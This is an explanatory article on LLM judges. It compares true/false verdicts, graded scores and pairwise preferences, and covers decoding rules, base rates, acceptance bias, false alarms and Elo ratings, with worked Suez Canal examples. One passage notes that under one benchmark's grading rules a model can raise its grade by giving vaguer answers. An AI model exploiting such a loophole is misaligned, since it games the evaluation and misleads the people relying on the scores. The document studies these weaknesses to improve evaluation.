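# True/false verdicts, graded scores and preferences from LLM judges: what each measures and how each fails

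## What an LLM judge is asked and what it returns

An LLM judge is a language model that evaluates the output of another model. Whoever runs the evaluation writes a prompt containing a question or task, one or two answers to it, and instructions on what to assess and how to reply. The judge returns a short judgment, such as "correct", "4" or "B", sometimes with a written rationale, and a program records the judgment.

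Researchers used to grade generated text in two ways. They could run an automatic metric, often a formula that counts the words an answer shares with a human-written text, or they could pay people to read the answers. Counting shared words works badly for summaries and conversation, where two good answers may have few words in common. People grade better, but they are slow and cost money. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe LLM judges as a cheap substitute that scales. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, point out that companies often run language models at a volume no team of reviewers could check in full. According to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), training on human preferences also made the models' writing so human-like that researchers began to try them as stand-ins for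 human graders.

*What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025. Fewer than 1% of the papers from before 2023 used an LLM judge, compared with 46% of those from 2025. By 2025, the share using human graders had fallen only from 51% to 43%, so most of the growth in LLM judges probably came from papers that also used human graders or would not have used them anyway. Only 16% of the 2025 papers reported checking the judge against people.

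Much of judges' output is reported as benchmark results. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports error rates from a model that listed the factual claims in each answer, looked them up on the web and marked each one true, false or unsure. Developers also use judges to pick training data. *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, in which a judge scores every candidate answer, the developer keeps the top fraction, and the next model trains on those answers.

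A judge's output matters more when it bears on whether to release a model. For the September 2026 system card of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran about 4,100 sessions in which one model probed the new model's behaviour and a judge model scored that behaviour on several dozen dimensions. Anthropic cautions that many of these scores are hard to interpret in absolute terms and serve mainly to compare models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment evaluations that can block even internal use of a model.

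### Three response formats

In an invented example, a user asks what year the Suez Canal opened. The right answer is 1869. One model replies with a polished paragraph: "The Suez Canal opened in November 1867, after years of digging directed by the French diplomat Ferdinand de Lesseps. It let ships sail between Europe and Asia without rounding Africa." Another replies only "1869."

The response format is the set of replies the prompt allows the judge to give. A binary verdict has two values, such as correct/incorrect or pass/fail. A graded score is a point on an ordered scale, such as 1 to 5 or 0 to 100. A pairwise preference is a choice of the better of two answers, sometimes with ties allowed.

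Gondara and colleagues wrote prompts for all three. In each, they instruct the judge to consider helpfulness, correctness, completeness and clarity, and provide the user's instruction with one or two responses. The prompts end as follows.

| Response format | Closing instruction | What the program records |
|---|---|---|
| Binary verdict | "Is this response of acceptable quality?" Reply ACCEPT or REJECT. | 1 or 0 |
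| Graded score | "Rate the response on a 1-5 scale", from very poor to excellent. Reply with the number only. | 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 |
| Pairwise preference | "Which response is better?" Reply that A or B is much better or slightly better, or that they tie. | A number from +2 (A much better) to −2 (B much better) |

A program can turn two graded scores into a preference by comparing them, and one score into a verdict by applying a pass mark. It cannot recover a score from a verdict such as ACCEPT, or from a preference, which doesn't show how good either answer is. The preferred answer may be excellent or just less bad than the other.

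### From probabilities to one recorded answer

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a separate rule picks one. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always picks the most likely token.

Suppose a judge has read the Suez paragraph and must reply "correct" or "incorrect". If its probabilities are 55% for "correct" and 45% for "incorrect", greedy decoding produces "correct". The recorded verdict would be the same if the probabilities were 99% and 1%.

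The same thing happens on a scale. Say that for one answer the judge gives 10% to a score of 3, 46% to 4 and 44% to 5. For a second answer it gives 10% to 3 and 90% to 4. Greedy decoding records a 4 for both, and they tie. A program could instead weight each score by its probability and add up:

- first answer: 0.10 × 3 + 0.46 × 4 + 0.44 × 5 = 4.34
- second answer: 0.10 × 3 + 0.90 × 4 = 3.90

The first answer now scores higher. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compares the two rules over 120 combinations of model and setting, and the weighted mean was more accurate in 92 of them. So a tie between two recorded scores may be due as much to the decoding rule as to the scale. Gondara and colleagues, who used greedy decoding throughout, make this point about their own results.

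The weighted mean can't always be computed, because many commercial interfaces do not reveal token probabilities. Those probabilities also may not measure the judge's confidence. Some evaluators let the model pick a token at random in proportion to its probability, so the same judge may give different replies to the same prompt. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) defines a judge's consistency as the stability of its replies across such repeated runs.

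### The question and the response format

In all of their prompts, Gondara and colleagues ask the judge whether a response is good. Even in the binary prompt, ACCEPT means "of acceptable quality", and correctness is just one of the four things the judge has to consider, so ACCEPT does not mean the judge found the answer true.

*UQLM* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) presents a software package that takes the opposite approach. Its judges always assess whether an answer is correct, but the user can choose the form of the reply: correct or incorrect; correct, incorrect or uncertain; any number between 0 and 1; or a five-point scale. The two sets of prompts show that the question and the response format are separate choices.

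| | Binary answer expected | Graded answer expected |
|---|---|---|
| Truth asked | "Is this answer correct?" Correct or incorrect (Bouchard and colleagues) | "How correct is this answer?" Five points from 0 to 1 (Bouchard and colleagues) |
| Quality asked | "Is this response acceptable?" ACCEPT or REJECT (Gondara and colleagues) | "How good is this response?" 1 to 5, or 0 to 100 (Gondara and colleagues) |

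In pairwise comparisons too, a judge can be asked either "Which answer is more accurate?" or "Which answer is better?", and the two questions may well have different winners.

People who compare "true/false" with "score out of ten" usually change both the question and the scale, moving from the top left of this table to the bottom right. For instance, a sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) asks for a rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. Suppose a judge gives the Suez paragraph 8 out of 10 on that prompt, but calls it incorrect when the prompt is "correct or incorrect?". We can't tell from these two results whether the finer scale made the judge lenient or the prompt stopped asking about the date. To find out, an experimenter has to change only the scale or only the question.

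The top right cell has its own problem, because a reply of 0.75 to "how correct is this answer?" might mean either that the answer is probably right or that most of it is right. The Suez paragraph gets the diplomat, the digging and the route right, and is wrong only about the date, which is what the user wanted to know. A judge quite sure of the correct date could defend 0.75 as the share of the paragraph that is right, or 0 as the probability that it answers the question correctly.

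### How one pair gets three rankings

Suppose the judge has the right date, from its training or from a search. If asked for true/false verdicts, it should call the paragraph incorrect and the bare answer correct. If asked to rate quality out of ten, it might give the paragraph 7 and the bare answer 5, because the prompt also rewards completeness and clarity, and a year alone is not very complete. If asked which answer is better, it might pick the paragraph for the same reason. These scores are invented, but longer answers do have an advantage in real grading. OpenAI's health benchmark deducts points for length because longer answers have more opportunities to satisfy the grading criteria.

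Scores and preferences can also disagree. The judge might give both Suez answers a 6 and still choose one when it sees them side by side. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports an experiment on 7,000 pairs with GPT-5 as the judge. In 3,662 of them, the separate scores tied although the study's own standard favoured one answer. On those pairs, a direct comparison produced a winner 97.9% of the time, with 78.5% accuracy, so it mostly recovered a real difference that the scores did not show. But a firm preference between two answers with nearly equal scores may also be close to arbitrary.

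If the judge does not have the right date, all three formats may favour the paragraph, because the judge can only assess how plausible an answer looks, and details such as a month and a diplomat make the paragraph look right. Evaluators usually address this by putting a reference answer, meaning a known correct answer (here "1869"), in the prompt, so that the judge only has to compare. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends this for factual tasks where the judge's own knowledge may be unreliable. It works for a test with an answer key but not for a live user's question, because nobody has written down the answer yet.

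### Verdicts against true labels

Once someone has established which answers are correct, an evaluator can sort a judge's binary verdicts into a two-by-two table. Here are made-up counts for 20 answers to questions about dates.

| | Judge's verdict: correct | Judge's verdict: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly correct | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Truly incorrect | 3 | 7 | 10 |

*Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) lays out its table in the same way and labels the cells true positives (9), false negatives (1), false positives (3) and true negatives (7). A judge adds a false positive if it passes the Suez paragraph and a false negative if it rejects the bare "1869", perhaps for being curt.

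Three numbers summarise the table:

- Sensitivity is the share of truly correct answers that the judge calls correct: 9 out of 10, or 90%.
- Specificity is the share of truly incorrect answers that the judge calls incorrect: 7 out of 10, or 70%.
- The base rate is the true share of correct answers in the set: 10 out of 20, or 50%. (Where the aim is to catch failures, the base rate may instead be the share of failing answers.)

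Sensitivity and specificity describe how the judge treats correct and incorrect answers, but the share of its passes that are wrong also depends on the base rate, the proportion of correct answers in the set. In the table above, the judge passes 12 answers, 3 of which are wrong. On a harder set of 50 answers, 10 correct and 40 incorrect, the same judge would pass 9 correct answers and 12 incorrect ones if its sensitivity and specificity held. More than half of the answers it passed would then be wrong.

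### Human labels

All of this presupposes a column of true labels, which in practice usually comes from people. A human label is a person's verdict, score or preference, which the evaluator uses as the standard for the judge. Agreement statistics measure how closely the two match. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that people either do not disagree or settle their disagreements by a fixed rule, and they treat the result as the truth. This is a reasonable assumption to start the mathematics from.

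A quality label records what particular people thought under particular instructions, and there may be no further fact for it to match. Readers often cannot find out what the instructions were. For *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 recent papers that used human graders for long generated texts, and only around half included the grading guidelines or a justification for the qualities assessed. Their own work shows that agreement is hard to reach even on factual questions. After training, their three assistants answered yes/no questions about what a paper did or did not report, and on a test batch of five papers they matched the lead authors' answers 81% of the time.

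When the question is whether a claim is true, the human label can be factually wrong. OpenAI had people independently assess claims that its GPT-5 fact-checking judge had already assessed, and the two agreed on 75% of them. When staff examined the disagreements, they found that the judge tended to catch more real errors than the people did. This is weak evidence that the judge was better overall, because OpenAI was inspecting its own tool and the system card gives no count. But it does show that a disagreement with a human label need not be the judge's mistake. A hurried annotator who does not look up the Suez Canal may mark the polished paragraph correct, and a judge that rightly rejects it is then recorded as giving a false negative.

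## How true/false verdicts are reached and where they go wrong

A judge that has to pass or fail the whole Suez paragraph must decide how much one wrong date matters. Many evaluators avoid this by splitting the output into claims, having the judge compare each claim with a reference answer or with evidence, and combining the verdicts by a fixed rule. OpenAI's fact-checker for GPT-5 works roughly like this.

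### Splitting an answer and adding up the verdicts

Here is one way to split the Suez paragraph.

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The canal opened in November 1867. | Incorrect |
| Years of digging came before the opening. | Correct |
| The French diplomat Ferdinand de Lesseps directed the digging. | Correct |
| The canal let ships sail between Europe and Asia without rounding Africa. | Correct |

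A program can now report that 75% of the claims are correct, or it can fail the paragraph because one claim is wrong. Neither rule accounts for which claim the user asked about. The percentage also depends on how the paragraph is split into claims. The canal did open in November, so if the month and the year are separate claims, four out of five are correct and the same paragraph scores 80%.

Splitting an answer can't reveal what the answer left out. To catch omissions, evaluators write a list of criteria in advance and ask the judge whether the answer meets each one. HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 benchmark of chatbot replies to health questions, uses such yes/no criteria. An evaluator can turn the verdicts into a total by assigning points to each criterion, with negative points for things a reply should not do. Here is an invented rubric for replies to a message about sudden chest pain.

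| Criterion | Points if met |
|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance | +10 |
| Asks how long the pain has lasted | +5 |
| Explains possible causes in plain words | +5 |
| Recommends a drug without asking what else the user takes | −10 |

A reply that meets only the first criterion gets 10 of a possible 20 points, or 50%. A reply that meets all four gets the same score, as does one that asks about the pain and explains the causes nicely but never mentions an ambulance. The total is a graded score built from binary verdicts. This is better than asking the judge for a number because a reader can look up which criteria produced the total.

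The individual verdicts are not very accurate, though. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested three of the cheaper LLM judges on criteria from HealthBench. Depending on the judge, 70% to 80% of the verdicts matched the majority of human raters. Judges also tend to make the same mistakes, so fewer of them cancel out in a total over thousands of criteria than if they were random. The study also included Jev, a classifier that returns only probabilities. On the errors Jev was most confident about, the LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about half the time if their mistakes were independent. Some of these shared errors may be errors in the human labels.

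An evaluator can send the judge one criterion per request or the whole rubric at once. Researchers often recommend sending one at a time, because a good impression on one criterion can influence the verdict on the next. Rao and Callison-Burch tried both and reached the same main conclusions.

### Grading against a reference answer

A short factual question leaves only one claim to check. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of such questions, along with a grader prompt that other benchmarks still copy. The judge receives the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and replies "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". Much of the prompt consists of examples that settle borderline cases. If the reference is 120k, then 124k and 115k are correct and 113k is incorrect, because a number has to match to the last significant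 figure of the reference. The prompt also allows slight misspellings of names. *SealQA* (2025) reuses the prompt, and one of its examples marks as correct an answer that names both of Barack Obama's daughters but adds that the writer would have to double-check.

The third grade lets an evaluator distinguish declining to answer from answering wrongly. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a later revision of the benchmark, scores a model by the harmonic mean of two percentages, the share of all questions it answered correctly and the share of attempted questions it answered correctly. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right out of 100, gets 20 wrong and declines 30. Its percentages are 50 and 71, and its score is 59. If it had guessed on those 30 and got 5 right, both percentages would be 55, so its score would drop to 55 even though it had answered more questions correctly.

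A judge with a reference answer only has to compare the response with it, which language models do well. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) had 11 people check the verdicts of a judge that was given a reference answer for every question. Across 3,212 annotations, they agreed with the judge 97.5% of the time.

LLM judges agree with human graders less when the answers are long and chatty. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, trained five models to write more warmly and used GPT-4o to judge whether their answers became less accurate. GPT-4o was given the question, the model's answer, a correct answer and an incorrect one. Two of the researchers graded 235 responses by the same rules. They agreed with each other on 95.7% of the responses, while GPT-4o agreed with one on 90.2% and with the other on 86.0%.

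The judge and the raters disagreed on 10% to 14% of responses. That is decent agreement, but warmth training raised the error rate by less than that, 7.4 percentage points on average. This doesn't invalidate the finding, because a judge that errs equally often on warm and ordinary answers would shrink the difference between them, not create one. A judge that errs more often on warm answers could create a false difference, and the published agreement figures can't rule this out because they pool both kinds of answer.

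A judge can't use a reference to check claims that the reference doesn't mention. *Fin-RATE* (2026), a benchmark of questions about company filings, therefore tells the judge to penalise only direct contradictions of the reference, since the judge doesn't have the documents needed to check anything else. Under that rule, if the reference gave only the year of the canal, a judge would pass a paragraph that gave the right year but named the wrong man as head of the digging.

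References can also mislead judges when a question has many good answers. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had judges look for errors in news summaries. Showing the judge the original article made its error reports more precise, but adding a correct reference summary as well erased 82% of that gain. A natural explanation is that the judge treated harmless differences from the reference as mistakes. A reference did help on questions with a single answer.

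Sometimes the judge overrules the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced correct reference answers with false ones and asked 13 judges to grade strictly by the reference they were given. On one set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy at grading this way fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, mostly because judges in this experiment rejected answers that matched the false reference. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Whether overruling is a fault depends on why the judge and the reference disagree. If the answer key contains a typing error, such as a wrong year, a judge that ignores it helps the evaluator. If the key is newer than the judge's training data, for example because a country has elected a new president, a judge that overrules it will mark up-to-date answers as wrong.

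### Judges without the evidence or the knowledge

Many outputs have no reference answer but can be checked against a source, such as a document the model was supposed to summarise. The judge needs to be given that source. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and replied that they did not contain the answer. Given only this reply, the judge found no error in any of three runs. When it was also given the passages, it identified a price range per square foot in one of them.

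The same researchers measured how much this matters on a benchmark of claims that people had labelled. They used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of flawed items the judge catches and the share of sound items it passes, so 50% is chance. Three judges scored between 56.5% and 58.7% without the source and between 77.5% and 79.5% with it. The worst judge with the source beat the best one without it, even though the judges' prices differed at least tenfold. In another of their experiments, a judge given only the most relevant 11% of the source text still caught 98% of the errors it had caught with the full text.

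Without a reference or a source, the judge has to rely on its own knowledge. *No Free Labels* (2025), by Krumdick and colleagues, examines how a judge can assess answers to a question it would get wrong itself. The researchers collected human labels for 1,200 responses, some to new business and finance questions and others to questions from an older benchmark whose faulty reference answers they had corrected by hand. They also had each judge answer the questions, and separated those it got right from those it got wrong.

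When the two strongest judges had to pick the more correct of two answers, they agreed with people much more often on questions they could answer correctly themselves. Giving them a reference answer written by a human expert removed much of this gap. A reference answer written by the judge helped only on questions the judge could already answer correctly.

An overall agreement figure can hide how poorly a judge grades questions it cannot answer itself. If a judge can answer 90% of a benchmark's questions, its average agreement will look fine, but the other 10% are the hard questions on which the best models differ. Newer judges can answer many questions that the judges in this study could not, so fewer questions cause this problem. However, the models they grade have also improved, and a judge grading a stronger model will still have to assess answers it could not have produced.

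### The bias towards acceptance

When a judge can't tell whether an output is right, it often passes it. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) measured this on feedback for beginning programmers. Fourteen language models wrote comments explaining the mistakes in 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students, and the same models then judged whether each comment was valid. Human experts labelled all the comments from six of the models, which took an estimated 200 hours for five of those six.

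Most judges recognised over 96% of the valid comments but caught under 25% of the invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid comments, 53.5%, while recognising only 83.8% of the valid ones, the lowest share of any judge.

This is easy to miss, because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid. At that rate, 1,000 comments would include 925 valid and 75 invalid ones. A judge that recognises 96% of the valid comments and 25% of the invalid ones would be right on about 907, which is a high score but lower than the 925 a program would get by calling every comment valid. The judge would also pass about 56 of the 75 invalid comments. A student who gets one of those is told to fix something that isn't broken, or to change a line that doesn't exist.

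The researchers tried two remedies. The first, a majority vote of all 14 judges, misestimated the share of valid comments by as much as 14.8 percentage points for one model, largely because nearly 10% of the judges' replies were missing or in the wrong format. Repairing the data reduced this error to 4.8 points. The second, a minority veto, counts a comment as invalid if at least 4 of the 14 judges call it invalid. Its largest error was 2.8 points.

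That small error is a bit misleading because the veto's mistakes nearly cancel in a count of valid comments. The veto passed 95.5% of valid comments but caught only 30.9% of invalid ones. In the example with 1,000 comments, it would reject 42 valid comments and pass 52 invalid ones. Anyone who uses the veto to decide which comments students see would be affected by all of these mistakes. More judges would not have helped much, since over a quarter of the invalid comments got past all 14. (The paper gives both 26% and 29%.) The researchers also needed human labels to find that four votes was the best threshold.

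Their other remedy is a regression that estimates how lenient each judge is and corrects for it. Let g be the share of a model's comments that are really valid, s the judge's sensitivity and c its specificity. The share of comments that the judge passes should then be

g × s + (1 − g) × (1 − c)

The first term covers valid comments that the judge recognises, and the second covers invalid comments that it misses. With 14 models judging 14 models, there are 196 observed pass rates and 42 unknowns: one g for each model, plus an s and a c for each judge. A computer searches for the best-fitting values. Human labels for some of the models prevent the search from ending at a solution in which the judges are right.

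Without any of those labels, the regression's error was 15.8 points, which is worse than voting. With one labelled model it matched the best vote, and with five it was off by 1.2 points on the sixth. The researchers call this a twofold improvement on the veto, but that may overstate the regression's advantage. The 1.2 appears to be an average over tests on one held-out model at a time, whereas the veto's 2.8 is its worst result on six. The method also assumes that a judge is equally lenient towards every model, which is doubtful if some models make subtler mistakes than others. And it corrects only the overall pass rate and can't identify which comments are bad, a problem that a later section takes up.

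Not every judge leans this way. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), the judge graded GPT-4o's answers to legal questions against official answers and was stricter than people. It wrongly rejected 10.8% of all answers, often because they were consistent with the official answer but less specific, and wrongly accepted only 0.9%. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) used OpenAI's o3 to judge whether AI-written reviews had found a contradiction that researchers had planted in a scientific paper. On papers with nothing planted, o3 correctly gave a verdict of no 99.9% of the time. When a review had found the planted contradiction, o3 recognised this 86.8% of the time. Both judges were given the right answer, while the judges of student feedback had no known correct comment to compare with. That probably explains some of the difference, though the tasks and models also differed.

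### When real failures are rare

When failures are rare, most of the outputs a strict judge flags can be acceptable ones. Suppose a company has a judge check 10,000 outputs, of which 20 are real failures. If the judge catches 95% of the failures and wrongly flags 2% of the acceptable outputs, it will flag 19 real failures and about 200 acceptable outputs.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
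| Real failures | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Acceptable outputs | 200 | 9,780 | 9,980 |
| Total | 219 | 9,781 | 10,000 |

Only 19 of the 219 flags, or about 9%, are right, even though the judge's verdicts are 98% accurate overall. Catching every failure would hardly change that share, since 20 of 220 is still 9%. Lowering the false alarm rate to 0.1% would help much more, because there would be only about 10 false alarms and roughly two thirds of the flags would be right.

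MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, ran into this problem with real products. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 judges that the company uses, each looking for one kind of failure, such as false claims, excessive praise or mishandled signs of distress. Analysts review the flags and decide whether the product needs changing. Over six months the judges flagged 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations, but a second judge that re-examined them confirmed only 6%. When a vendor updated the model behind the factual accuracy judge, the pass rate dropped from 97% to 11% in a day, even though the products had not got worse.

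The team made three changes. It ran many of the judges several times on the same output and raised a flag only if every run returned "fail". It chose a judge model separately for each kind of failure. It also rewrote the instructions so that only clear, material failures counted. For example, the old instructions for excessive praise had the judge flag any response with three praising phrases close together, so it flagged teachers' chatbots for being friendly while correcting a student's work. The new instructions require at least five such phrases, and the praise must crowd out the teaching.

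On a fixed set of 2,482 test cases, the number of flags fell from 4,002, of which 24 (0.6%) were correct, to 88, of which 43 (49%) were correct. The judges also flagged all 570 blatant failures that the team had constructed as a separate test set.

The drop from 4,002 flags to 88 is too large to explain away, but the exact percentages are less reliable. The team checked the old flags partly by fixed rules and the new ones entirely by hand. It also tuned the judges on the same 2,482 cases it used to report the results. The blatant failures were deliberately made obvious, so catching all of them is little evidence of how the judge handles moderate ones, which the softened instructions now tell it to let through.

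It is also hard to tell which change reduced the false alarms. Repeated runs seem to have helped less than expected, because most false alarms came back on the next run. If false alarms were independent, a judge with a 2% false-alarm rate would raise one in all three of its runs less than once in 100,000 outputs. But when the team went from one run to three for three of its judges and changed nothing else, flags fell by only about 40%. Five of the final judges run only once, and the team's own logs suggest that the rewritten instructions were the main cause of the improvement.

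### What a verdict leaves out

MagicSchool changed the threshold between pass and fail by rewriting its instructions. Every binary verdict depends on a threshold for how wrong an answer can be before it fails. Usually nobody has written that threshold down, so the judge has to choose one, and the verdict doesn't show which it chose.

Even when evaluators write down what counts as correct, their rules differ. Suppose a model is asked for the names of Barack Obama's children and answers only "Malia". *SimpleVQA* (2025), which applies SimpleQA's three grades to questions about images, lists this as an example of an incorrect answer. Ibrahim and colleagues, however, told their judge to accept an answer if any part of it matched the correct one, and by that rule "Malia" should pass. Neither rule is unreasonable, but accuracy under one can't be compared with accuracy under the other, and a reader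 who sees only "82% correct" can't tell which rule was used.

*SENECA* (2026) makes the threshold explicit. The judge rates how well an answer matches the reference from 0 to 100, and a program counts anything above 70 as correct. Readers can see the cutoff and move it to check whether the results hold. However, the choice of 70 is somewhat arbitrary, and a fixed cutoff assumes that the judge uses the scale consistently.

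An LLM judge can identify an error and still give a lenient verdict. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compared LLM judges with experts who graded students' mathematics, and sometimes the judge named the student's key mistake but still gave too many marks. Clearer instructions about how many marks to deduct for a mistake might fix that, but better error detection would not. These were graded scores, but a judge could also notice an error and reply "correct". This matters for the acceptance bias because low specificity doesn't show whether a judge missed the flaw in invalid feedback or noticed it and accepted the feedback anyway.

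A true/false verdict also hides the size of an error. Answers of 1867 and 1492 are both marked incorrect, which is fine for a quiz, but someone trying to improve a model would want to know whether its answers are getting closer. Verdicts also lose detail when a claim is only partly true. "De Lesseps designed and built the Suez Canal" is true in that he led the project but false in that he wasn't an engineer, and a judge must still choose one verdict. Splitting the claim further helps, but only until its parts can't be divided again.

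A verdict can also be right by luck. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), people checked separately whether a judge was right to flag an answer and whether it had found the actual error. The coding scheme includes a category for flags that are correct for the wrong reason, which the usual two-by-two table counts as successes.

Many evaluators add a third option so that the judge doesn't have to choose between true and false, but this option can mean different things. SimpleQA's "not attempted" means the answer made no claim, while "incomplete" means it was only partly there. "Cannot assess" describes the judge, which lacks the knowledge or evidence to decide. Confusing these meanings can distort grades. *Cortex* (2026), which uses a recent version of the SimpleQA grader, has the judge mark incomplete answers as incorrect and very vague ones as not attempted, so a model can improve its grade by being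 vaguer.

When verdicts include a middle category such as "incomplete", how the evaluator counts it can matter more than the choice of judge. *Climate Finance Bench* (2025) compared LLM judges with people on 330 answers, each labelled correct, incomplete or incorrect. When "correct" and "incomplete" counted as matching, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a small Llama model agreed with people about equally often, on 83.9% and 84.4% of answers. When the two labels counted as different, Claude's agreement fell to 68.7% and Llama's to 54.2%.

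"Cannot assess" is the most useful of the three when the judge may lack evidence, because the judge would otherwise have to guess. In Rao and Callison-Burch's study, judges could reply that a criterion was met, unmet or impossible to assess, and the researchers excluded the "impossible to assess" replies when they calculated accuracy. This is sensible, but a judge can then look better by declining the hard cases, so agreement statistics need adjusting. An answer's score also depends on how these replies are counted. If a judge finds that an answer meets six criteria out of ten, fails two and can't assess two, the score is 75% if the unassessed criteria are excluded, 60% if they count as failures and 80% if they count as passes.

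The option also works only if the judge uses it when it should. The judge that was given no passages about the cost of a second floor couldn't check the reply, yet it found no fault with it three times in a row. A judge that doesn't detect that information is missing will pass such an answer even if the prompt offers the option.

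## What graded scores and preferences measure and where they go wrong

A judge that grades the Suez paragraph on a scale can take off marks for the wrong date instead of having to pass or fail the whole paragraph. How many it takes off depends on how the prompt defines the scores, and many prompts hardly define them.

### From a rubric to a number

A typical scoring prompt names a quality, defines it briefly and gives a range. *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) used language models to rate the coherence of news summaries from 1 to 5. The prompt explained that a coherent summary is well structured and builds from sentence to sentence, but it didn't describe any of the five scores, so the difference between a 3 and a 4 was left to the judge. Other rubrics describe at least the ends of the scale. In the rubric for *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark of proposals for AI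 safety research, a 1 is comparable to typical language model output and a 5 to a proposal from a full-time researcher.

Describing each score in the rubric makes it more likely that two judges mean the same thing by a 5, but it doesn't guarantee that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. Averaging the scores treats those steps as equal.

Liu and colleagues noticed two problems with recording the number the judge writes. On some tasks one number dominated, such as 3 on a scale of 1 to 5. The judges also usually wrote whole numbers, even when the prompt asked for decimals, so many texts tied. Liu and colleagues instead recorded the mean of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each. GPT-4's token probabilities were not available at the time, so they ran it 20 times on each text and used the share of runs that returned each score as that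 score's probability.

| | Runs returning 3 | Runs returning 4 | Runs returning 5 | Most common score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First summary | 0 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 5 = 4.4 |
| Second summary | 8 | 12 | 0 | 4 | 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.6 |

The weighting helped GPT-3.5, the weaker judge, more than GPT-4. Liu and colleagues compared the scores with human ratings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated. The weighting raised the correlation from 0.346 to 0.401 for GPT-3.5, but only from 0.502 to 0.514 for GPT-4. GPT-4 did better without the weights on Kendall's tau, another rank statistic, but the researchers attribute this to the many ties and consider that comparison unfair.

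Evaluators still use the method. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses it to score how well a response adheres to human values, from 0 to 100. If the judge gives 60% probability to a score of 30 and 40% to a score of 40, the response gets 34. The paper's printed formula weights each score by its raw probability, while the one in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* first divides each probability by the total for all allowed scores. The results differ when the judge gives some probability to other tokens, such as the word "eighty". If 10% goes to such tokens and 90% to the number 80, the first formula gives 72 and the second gives 80.

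A weighted score can also hide a judge's uncertainty. Suppose a judge can't determine whether the date in the Suez paragraph is right, so it gives 50% probability to a score of 1 and 50% to a score of 5. The weighted score is 3, the same as for a mediocre answer where the judge gives 100% probability to a score of 3.

### From choices to ratings

A pairwise preference needs no scale, but a single choice orders only two answers. To rank many models, evaluators collect many choices and fit ratings to them, often with the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each language model a strength, which is a positive number, and assumes that the chance of A's answer beating B's is

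a / (a + b)

where a and b are the two strengths. A computer searches for the strengths that make the observed choices most likely. Suppose a judge prefers A to B in three quarters of their comparisons, and B to C in two thirds of theirs. If B's strength is 1, then A's is 3 and C's is 0.5. The model predicts that A will beat C in 3 / 3.5, or 86%, of comparisons, even if nobody has compared them.

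Leaderboards often show ratings on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, give the formula for A's expected result against B, where R stands for a rating:

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

The Elo formula is the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale. A model that is three times as strong as another has a rating 191 points higher. A tie counts as half a win for each side. In chess, ratings change after every game, so the order of the games affects the result. Wu and Aji therefore repeated their calculation 10,000 times with the comparisons in random order.

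Ratings are only meaningful relative to each other. Adding 500 points to every model's rating would not change any prediction, so you can't tell from a rating whether a model's answers are any good. Suppose models A and B answer 100 questions about dates, and the judge prefers A's answer 75 times because it is better written. A's rating will be 191 points higher than B's whether both models got every date right or both got every date wrong.

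Allowing ties doesn't show whether either answer is correct, because two answers can tie by being equally right or equally wrong. An evaluator can add "both are wrong" to the allowed replies, but the judge then has to decide whether the answers are true as well as which one is better.

### Style and truth in one score

Graded and pairwise prompts usually ask about quality in general, so the judge has to combine several qualities into one score or preference. The prompt rarely specifies how much each quality counts. For example, a judge might rate the two Suez answers out of ten on three qualities and take the average.

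| | Accuracy | Completeness | Clarity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished paragraph (1867) | 2 | 9 | 9 | 6.7 |
| "1869." | 10 | 3 | 6 | 6.3 |

The false answer wins even though the judge noticed the error. If the judge had missed it, the paragraph would have won by more.

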